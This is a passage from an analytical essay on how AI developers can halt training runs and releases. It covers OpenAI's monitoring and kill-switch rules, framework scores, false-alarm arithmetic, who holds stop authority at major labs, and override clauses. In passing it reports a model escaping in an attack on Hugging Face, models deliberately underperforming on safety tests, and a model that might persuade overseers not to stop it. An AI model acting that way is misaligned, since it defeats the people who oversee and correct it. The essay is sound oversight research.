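OpenAI published a stricter rule in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for activity such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research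 teams. Those teams are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, since doubt is enough to cause an interruption, whereas staff in most organisations have to justify one. However, "expected to" is weaker than "must", and the model can keep running for up to an hour after the system first flags a problem. The monitoring is compulsory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as one OpenAI calls Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools. In November, OpenAI reported that it also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

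The rule failed in September because the people responsible did not share an understanding of what should follow an alert. A monitor in the system that OpenAI had described a month earlier flagged that a model had contacted an outside chatbot. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. That is five times as long as the teams had to rule out a false alarm.

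In Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks it before producing output. Raj reports that a monitoring system can itself order a job to end, after which the software refuses the job's requests. The 35-second limit starts only when the order arrives, so a job can still run for a long time if the decision to stop it is slow. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate systems for withdrawing a model from its public products.

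### When the safety process fails

A safety process can fail even when there has been no incident or sign of a dangerous capability. A monitor may be off, a test may turn out to be invalid, or staff may find that they skipped a required review. In each case the developer has lost some of its grounds for believing the work is safe, which could be a reason to stop until it recovers them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't treat a suspected safeguard failure or a reported breach of the framework as a trigger for a stop. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the information and reviewing whether they are sufficient. If an employee reports a breach, the company investigates and takes "appropriate and proportional" corrective action. The framework also covers models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. In that case,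 OpenAI would find a better way of testing or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. If that estimate is Critical, the assumption could lead indirectly to a halt. Otherwise, work can continue during the investigation.

Constantin reports, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face attack because it had underestimated what the model could do. No alarm could therefore have triggered a stop, but a rule forbidding the work without a functioning monitor would have applied before the attack began.

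OpenAI has since built one such rule into its software. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that if Control Room goes down, model output stops across the research infrastructure. Engineers call this design "fail-closed". The trigger is mandatory and requires no judgement about whether anything dangerous is happening. An ordinary software fault can therefore interrupt every connected research job, which OpenAI apparently considers acceptable. The company also requires an approved safety case before starting any research job in which a model acts as an agent, but this requirement does not settle what happens if the safety case later proves wrong.

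### Vague triggers and the case for judgement

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework and criterion, they gave a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

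Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

The study treats a commitment to pause as the last step in a chain of if-then rules. If a measure of danger passes a set level, a measure of protection must pass a corresponding level, and if it can't, the developer pauses development or deployment until it can. The study places these rules under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17%. Combining the best practices would raise the score to only 39%, the lowest such figure among the study's four areas. This area also covers how much risk a company will accept. No company scored as high as 25% on that, and a pause rule can hardly be precise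 if the company has not decided how much risk is too much.

Stelling and colleagues complain that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision. Outsiders therefore can't predict when a company will stop or establish afterwards that it should have. METR's finding that eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development is compatible with this criticism, because METR recorded only whether a condition existed, and a condition can leave the company almost free to ignore it.

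The scores are limited because they involve subjective judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vague framework may still stop promptly, and OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August went beyond anything its framework clearly required. The researchers also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. I accept that point, but it doesn't apply to the wording on pauses, because a company doesn't need decades of experience to write "will" instead of "may".

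Developers have reasons for keeping some judgement. Microsoft says its qualitative thresholds let it adapt to different models and contexts while the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. OpenAI points out that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because better tools or prompting may later bring out more. A fixed pass mark could therefore clear a dangerous model. With room for judgement, OpenAI could treat Astra as potentially Critical before it had proof. A rigid rule may also go out of date within months, or force a halt over a test that turns out to be faulty.

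These arguments support using judgement to add caution, but they are much less convincing as a defence of using it to remove caution, because the managers who interpret an ambiguous result often want the model released. A framework could keep most of the benefit by letting staff use judgement to order a stop but not to waive one. Crossing a set threshold would always require a stop, and staff could also order one if other evidence worried them despite acceptable scores. A faulty test would then cause some needless stops, which the developer could end once it had shown the fault.

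The law may be making vague commitments more attractive to developers. Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company runs much less risk of a fine if it promises only to consider stopping than if it promises to stop at a definite point.

### The false-alarm problem

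For incidents, the best trigger depends heavily on how often alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer carries out 100,000 runs a year, five of them dangerous. Its monitor catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 99,995 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 | 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100 | about 105 |
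| Share of alarms | 4.7% | 95.3% | 100% |

Only about five of the 105 alarms are real, even though the monitor is very accurate. Harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by almost 20,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more alarms than the dangerous runs do.

If staff have to confirm an alarm before they stop anything, all five dangerous runs continue while they investigate. Staff will also learn that alarms are usually false. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 95% of the time but would let every dangerous run go ahead.

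If each alarm instead ends the run permanently, the developer loses about 100 harmless runs to stop five dangerous ones. Some of those harmless runs may have taken weeks of work, and researchers would soon press for a less sensitive monitor.

A short automatic pause prevents most of the harm from dangerous runs and most of the disruption to harmless ones. If each alarm suspends a run for 30 minutes while someone investigates, the 105 pauses add up to about 52 hours over the year, or less than two seconds per run across all 100,000 runs. There are about 20 false alarms for every real one, so the pause is worthwhile if letting a dangerous run continue for half an hour would do more than 20 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. This is almost certainly true of a run that is breaking into another company's systems.

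A person still has to review each alarm after the pause, because the monitor can't distinguish the five real alarms from the false ones. But a reviewer who knows that most alarms are false may approve every restart. The run should therefore stay off until someone has established that the alarm was false and recorded why. OpenAI's August rule has a similar default, except that the activity continues during the 30 minutes of checking. Control Room can pause a job as well as end it, so the company could now pause the activity first and then check, as it already does when a model reaches the internet.

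The argument weakens if the monitor is worse. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and 500 hours of pauses, and reviewers would have less time for each alarm. A single software fault might also set off hundreds of alarms at once. If a capable model learned to evade the monitor, no rule about responding to alarms would help with the runs the monitor missed.

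The calculation also does not apply easily to capability thresholds. Staff can often check in half an hour whether a model has reached an outside network, but finding out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon may take weeks of expert trials. A pause of that length is much more disruptive, so developers have a stronger case for using judgement before ordering one.

OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its monitors are accurate enough for automatic stops to cause as little disruption as they do in this example.

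## Who can order a stop, and whose order prevails?

OpenAI claims it can halt research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Unless a monitor gives that order automatically, a person has to, and developers' published rules mostly leave the decision to senior executives. Staff who watch a training run can usually only report what they see. Directors can overrule the executives, but they are unlikely to be available in the first hour.

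### OpenAI's chain of authority

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

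The advisory group depends on the people it advises. The chief executive or his designee appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, whose decision is final within the group. OpenAI writes that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership may decide without its advice. This lets a chief executive halt a model in an emergency without waiting for a meeting. It also lets him release one without hearing the group's view, although delaying a stop is usually much more dangerous than delaying a launch.

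Under the framework's fast-track, the group handles an urgent report more quickly, and its chair coordinates with leadership on an "immediate reaction". The fast-track doesn't change who decides, and it gives neither the chair nor the group a power to stop anything. The framework has no provision for what happens if the chair can't reach anyone in leadership.

The first version of the framework (OpenAI, December 2023) had the same three levels but kept the board better informed. The team that ran the tests sent a monthly report to the board as well as to management, and the board received documents about decisions without having to ask. Management also consulted the board when it appointed the advisory group. The 2025 decision-making rules contain none of these provisions, though the committee may request any information it needs.

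The 2023 version also recommended safety drills at least once a year. Staff would rehearse a fast-moving emergency, partly to test how well the company's response would withstand commercial and cultural pressure. In 2025 OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and focused on continuous red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. Red-teaming may find a weak safeguard, but it doesn't test whether staff can reach the head of safety at night.

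OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, would have authority to "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". A power to delay can be used before management has committed to a launch, unlike a power to reverse decisions.

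| Date | Source of the rule | Who decides on a release | What the board or its committee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or designee | The board may reverse the decision or order another course |
| September 2024 | Company announcement | Management | The committee, with the full board, may delay a release |
| April 2025 | Second Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or designee | The committee reviews decisions; the board may reverse them |
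| October 2025 | Undertakings to two attorneys general | Management | The committee may require safeguards or halt a release |

All four arrangements centre on releases, but much of what OpenAI stopped in 2026 was research. For example, it paused running frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could execute code. The chief executive can presumably order such a pause under his general authority, but the framework's decision rules don't give anyone closer to the work that power.

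### The undertakings to the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of its owners. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. In October 2025, the Delaware attorney general issued a statement of no objection and the California attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, both subject to conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors.

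The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Under the undertakings, it can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even where the company's risk thresholds would permit a release, and it doesn't have to find a breach of the framework first.

The quoted words cover releases and don't mention training or internal use. The committee's oversight extends to how OpenAI develops models, and one could argue that a power to require safety measures includes a power to pause a training run. Management could reply that the text mentions only halts to releases. Whether the power extends beyond releases would have mattered in July 2026, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing.

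The undertakings are nevertheless firmer than the framework, which management can amend, because OpenAI can't drop them by itself and the attorneys general can object if the company disregards them. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as an observer. But most of the other directors sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the committee oversees a company that its own members help to direct.

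A second board has a role in Europe. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's Irish subsidiary is the provider of its most capable models in the European Union, and the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes". They could presumably withdraw a model from the European market if the law required it. The framework does not explain what would happen if they wanted a halt and the American company's management did not.

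### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

At Anthropic, executives have also made the first decision. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for putting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into practice. Under version 2.2 of the policy, this officer approved training and release decisions. The officer and the chief executive together judged whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the approval of either.

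In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's role to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, as is Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Both have the standing to get an unpopular order obeyed, which helps. But a second signature from a fellow founder is a weaker check than one from someone with less at stake in the company.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy in February 2026. The powers of the board and the Trust come mainly from the company's certificate of incorporation, so they don't depend on which version is in force.

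The Trust is a body of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a "purpose trust", meaning its trustees serve a stated aim instead of a set of beneficiaries. The aim, which mirrors Anthropic's own, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic created a class of stock for the Trust, Class T, which carries no right to profits.

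Anthropic called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, was joining. This phrase could suggest that the Trust can veto models, which it cannot. In an announcement about another trustee, Anthropic described the Trust's role more narrowly, saying that it selects directors and advises the board and management.

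Anthropic described these arrangements in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it revised several times before the sale, as in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, but that the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The Trust also doesn't manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

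The Trust therefore cannot halt a training run or a release directly. If management refused to stop a dangerous run, the trustees could ask the board to intervene. If the board also refused, the trustees would have to agree to remove directors, then find and elect replacements. The new majority would then have to meet and order the chief executive to stop the run, or replace him. This process might work against a reckless policy that lasts for months, but it would be far too slow for the emergency at 2 a.m.

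The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. This gives them time to object or to prepare to change the directors. However, the right covers board actions, and executives normally decide whether a particular run continues.

The founders have a separate source of control, a single Class F share held through a jointly owned company. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's group. If the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, found that the first draft contained no such share and left control with the Trust.

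The founders cannot use this share to choose the Trust's directors, so a board majority elected by the Trust could order a stop against their wishes. It is less certain that the order would survive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, says that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders hold another special class of stock, which votes only on limited matters. Anthropic's original design for the Trust also let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company reasonably described this as a failsafe for an experimental structure, but it means that the Trust is strongest when its opponents are divided.

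*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the prospectus, went further and argued that the legal terms might leave the Trust with no real power. The later disclosures show that this is too strong, because a right to replace most of the board is substantial. The post also warned that, after what happened at OpenAI in 2023, people should not assume that power inside an AI company matches what is on paper, and this warning is harder to dismiss.

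The listing may also make a stop more expensive, because investors can now react to a halt within minutes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, against an offer price of $83. Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so they should find it harder to claim later that a safety stop surprised them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to go public, asks who would keep the authority to stop the company's next model and whether outsiders would notice its use. Management and the board still have that authority. Outsiders might well not notice, because a pause before release doesn't remove anything customers already use.

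### Google DeepMind's councils

Under version 2 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, corporate governance bodies approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. The framework gives as examples Google DeepMind's councils for artificial general intelligence safety and for responsibility and safety, and a compliance council at Google. It joins them with "and/or", which leaves unclear which must agree and which prevails in a dispute. The management and board of Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, could overrule any of the three.

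### What corporate law supplies

General company law covers some questions that a developer's own documents don't. Under Section 141 of Delaware's corporation code, the board directs the business unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The board can order almost any lawful stop, and its order prevails over the chief executive's. It appoints the senior officers and can normally dismiss them. Shareholders elect directors but can't instruct them to halt or restart a model.

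Under the business judgement rule, Delaware courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome. A board that halted a costly training run on credible evidence would therefore be unlikely to lose a shareholder lawsuit, even if the danger turned out not to be real.

The law requires directors to pay attention to danger, but only in a general way. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a lower Delaware court held that officers must watch for serious warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards. An AI developer's board that never asked about escaped models could face a similar claim.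 Such claims rarely succeed, and shareholders bring them after the harm has occurred.

Company law is least helpful in the first few hours of an emergency. Directors act at meetings, which they may hold by phone or video. Without a meeting, they normally need every member's consent in writing or by electronic message. The board therefore has to delegate in advance the power to stop work if anyone is to use it quickly. A board can resolve that the engineer on call may suspend any run for 12 hours and that no manager may reverse her decision during that time, but the law doesn't create such a power by default.

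Section 110 of the same code, "Emergency bylaws", is less relevant than its title suggests. It lets a board adopt special bylaws that operate after an attack on the United States, during a nuclear disaster, or during another catastrophe, such as a pandemic. Because directors may be dead, unreachable or unable to travel, the bylaws can relax the rules on calling meetings, reduce the number of directors needed for a valid decision, and name substitutes for missing directors. A company can also set lines of succession for officers who can't do their jobs.

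Section 110 is thus meant to keep a company able to make decisions during a catastrophe, not to stop a dangerous product. A model that fails a safety test is not the kind of catastrophe the section covers, and a board that can still meet doesn't need emergency bylaws to halt a training run. If an AI system disabled communications across a region, the section might well apply, but it would determine who could act as the board without requiring the board to stop anything.

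One of the section's default rules could weaken oversight in an AI emergency. If too few directors can attend, officers who are present count as directors, in order of rank, until there are enough for a valid meeting. This makes sense after an earthquake, but in a dispute about whether management should have stopped a model, it could fill the board with the managers whose conduct is in question. A developer could avoid this by adopting emergency bylaws that name independent substitutes.

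### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Formal authority is much less effective if the people who must carry out an order refuse. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had the legal power to dismiss him. Investors had no seats on the board and no vote.

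More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a company that could no longer build or run its models. Altman was back within five days, as CNN recounted the following month, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

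CNN reported that OpenAI's new safety framework formally gave the board the "right to reverse decisions" made by management. However, the previous board had just failed to enforce a more fundamental right.

The episode is an imperfect test of a safety stop. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board also lacked the accurate safety information it would have needed to order a well-founded stop.

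A halt might be easier to enforce than a dismissal. Employees would keep their jobs and their chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, employees also stood to lose a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some employees might welcome a halt, because many AI workers signed the July 2026 appeal about the pace of development. The 2023 board gave staff and investors only a brief, vague explanation, and a board that published specific evidence of danger would probably keep more support.

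But these advantages depend on a chief executive who accepts the halt. If he refuses, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, which has already failed. The undertakings of 2025 help because a committee whose order executives ignored could turn to two attorneys general outside the company. Staff can't force a state official to back down by threatening to work for Microsoft. The powers that the prospectus describes give Anthropic's trustees no comparable ally.

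### A stop that any worker can start

The opposite approach gives the first decision to the people who work most closely with the machine. The most developed version for AI is in Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She imagines that the US government has taken control of efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without arguing for it. Her proposals draw on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

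Her protocol for an emergency pause works as follows.

1. A member of the technical staff suspects that a model poses an extreme and imminent risk, for instance because it is trying to break out of its training environment. However junior, she may halt the run at once.
2. She tells a designated point of contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role.
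3. Within about an hour, she justifies the pause in a report to the project's internal compliance and risk monitoring teams.
4. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes within several more hours to the board and to a senior official in the executive branch.
5. Unless staff resolve the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case.

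The authority needed to order a pause therefore starts near zero and increases with the pause's length. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a worker has to convince several levels of management before anything stops.

The point of contact must not interact with the model while on duty. Hastings-Woodhouse fears that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk its overseers out of stopping it, and someone who has never interacted with it is harder to influence. But one unreachable person could then block every pause. A project could reduce this risk by appointing a deputy or letting the engineer act alone if nobody answers within a few minutes.

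The president could also halt any run, for example if a rival state threatened war over the project. Because the data centres are meant to be cut off from outside networks, there would be no remote switch, and the president would have to go through the same point of contact. Under the protocol, many people can ask for a stop, but there is only one route for carrying it out, which reduces the chance of confused or forged orders.

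A pause helps only if news of it reaches senior people quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated message within ten minutes. OpenAI no longer emphasizes drills, which looks like a loss by comparison.

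### Cords, rigs and the right to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse draws a parallel with Toyota, where any production-line worker who suspects a safety or quality problem may pull a cord, the "Andon cable". She says this stops the line automatically. According to Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004), however, the pull summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. Pulling the cord therefore causes little disruption, and workers do it routinely.

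An AI developer could make short pauses so routine that nobody needs courage to start one. It should be more careful about allowing a delay between the call for a pause and the pause itself. A badly fitted door on an assembly line does no more harm if the line runs for another 30 seconds, but a model that has reached an outside network may copy data or attack another system in that time.

Her second parallel is stop-work authority, a common policy in construction and manufacturing that lets employees refuse to continue in hazardous conditions without punishment. American law supports part of this. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor, shortly after a colleague fell through it to his death. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. The Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that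 protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the rule lets workers withdraw their own labour but doesn't entitle them to halt a whole project. Engineers at an AI developer would also rarely be in physical danger.

Offshore drilling offers a closer precedent. Under US rules adopted in 2013, everyone on a rig has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Work resumes only when the one person at the facility who holds "ultimate work authority" determines that the danger is over, and that decision must be in writing. The regulator had good reason not to rely on company policy alone, because the Deepwater Horizon's workers already had stop-work authority when a blowout killed 11 of them in 2010.

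### More hands on the switch

One reason to give many people the power to stop work is that a dangerous run is then more likely to be halted. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent decisions, that three levels of management must all agree to halt the run, and each is 80% likely to agree. The run stops about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If instead any one of ten engineers can halt it, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the danger and acting, the run stops about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

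The more people can order a stop alone, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. If each of ten engineers independently has a 1% chance of halting a harmless run in any week, the developer will suffer a needless stop in almost one week out of ten. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse", and it applies to any action that several people can each take alone. It is a strong argument against letting any single employee release a model, but a much weaker one against letting an employee order a one-hour pause, because the developer can easily reverse the mistake.

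The calculation also assumes that the ten engineers judge independently. If they all rely on one faulty monitor, or each expects a colleague to act, the extra people add little.

An employee might also halt work out of malice. Hastings-Woodhouse considers making staff request a pause from the compliance or risk team, which would review the request quickly. She prefers to let staff pause work immediately because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours or even minutes, and she expects that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit sabotage. A saboteur could still call repeated short pauses, so a developer might send a second pause on the same evidence straight to review.

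Workers may be more likely to stop a run too late than too early, especially when their manager wants it to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the example of airlines, which began training junior crew members to speak up after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. She also proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Ideally, its members come from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and can appeal. This process would be too slow to stop a run, but an engineer could use it if her superiors ended her pause too soon.

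This model would be easier to set up in a single national project than in an existing company. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to include technical experts and to have binding legal authority from Congress, whereas a private developer's board may know little about AI and has shareholders to consider. A national project would also face less pressure from domestic competitors. But any developer could adopt the first hour of her protocol by letting its engineers pause a run and requiring a more senior decision to restart it.

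Such a rule would also settle most conflicts between orders. In the invented case, the engineer wants the run off and her manager wants it on. Under OpenAI's published framework or Anthropic's former one, the more senior person would usually prevail. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, the engineer's order would stand for the first hour regardless of rank, and the manager would have to argue his case to the reviewers while the model was off. The final decision would still depend on seniority, but only after someone other than the manager had looked at the evidence.

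## When may a developer set aside its own safety rules?

The manager who wants an unreliable monitor off until Monday is asking for a rule override, and published safety frameworks contain almost nothing that covers his case. Developers wrote their override clauses mainly for when a rival is building dangerous AI with weaker safeguards. The earliest clause applied to an imminent global catastrophe, while later ones apply to situations much closer to ordinary competition.

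### The extreme-emergency clause of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But the passage on updating the policy allows for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency.

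Anthropic might loosen its safety rules if, for example, a "clearly bad actor" such as a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI would also have to be useful for the defence. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with government authorities, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

The condition that AI must help with the defence limits the purposes for which Anthropic could loosen its rules. It could skip safety steps to build a model that would help stop the rogue state, but not to protect its market share.

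The clause was much less strict about what happened next. Anthropic had to consult a government but didn't need its consent. The clause set no limit on how far the rules could loosen and no date for restoring them. The rogue state was only an example, so the company would decide what else counted as an extreme emergency. However, the clause's position in the document suggests that emergency changes had to follow the same process as other updates. Updates needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic promised to write them into the policy before acting on them. If so, a secret override would have broken the policy.

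Under the same document, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, so it might relax its safeguards if dangerous information became widely available. But a footnote excludes other companies' language models from this comparison, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make a catastrophic risk from its own acceptable.

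### OpenAI's fast-track

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published three months later, had no comparable clause, but it already contained the fast-track for urgent reports. In 2023, the team that ran the tests could request it. The 2025 framework keeps the procedure almost word for word but replaces "the Preparedness team" with "we", so it is no longer clear which employees may request it.

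The fast-track speeds up a review without waiving any safeguard. It also responds to a growing risk, so it would usually lead to tighter rules. A chief executive who wanted to skip a step would find his power to decide without the advisory group more useful, since he needs no emergency or stated reason to use it.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's second set of policies, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. Under version 2.2, these measures had to give "the same level of assurance" as the missing safeguards while being faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic might, for example, block some of the model's answers or store the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic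 would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights.

This form of override is fairly safe because it changes the method of protection without lowering the standard. It still depends on two executives judging correctly that the substitute is as good. As with releases, they only had to inform the board and the Trust.

According to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by an Anthropic employee, the company had also warned all along that it might revise its policy to remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in the 2023 emergency clause, because a rival can fail to match a commitment without bringing the world close to catastrophe.

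OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more detailed provision. It applies when another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
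- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The provision is about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm while denying useful answers to honest customers. This argument is reasonable when applied to a single model that offers nothing new, but much weaker if criminals would find OpenAI's model cheaper, more reliable or easier to use than the rival's.

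OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the provision. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower the standard in a routine review, where the framework doesn't expressly require a public acknowledgement.

### Changing the rule instead

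A developer does not need an override clause if it can amend a rule or break it without consequences. Both have happened at Anthropic, on a small scale.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several departures from it, which it lists in its log of policy updates (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. Anthropic's reasons were that short deadlines produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably.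 These reasons are plausible, but both changes relaxed requirements that the company had missed.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer required the company to protect their weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks in question. Even if that is right, the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company changed its mind about the risk or found the original rule too difficult to meet.

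An amendment is in some ways better than an override, because anyone can read the new rule and compare it with the old one. Its important drawback is that it replaces the original rule, whereas an override leaves that rule in place, so the developer has to return to it or explain why it hasn't.

### The pledge to pause after February 2026

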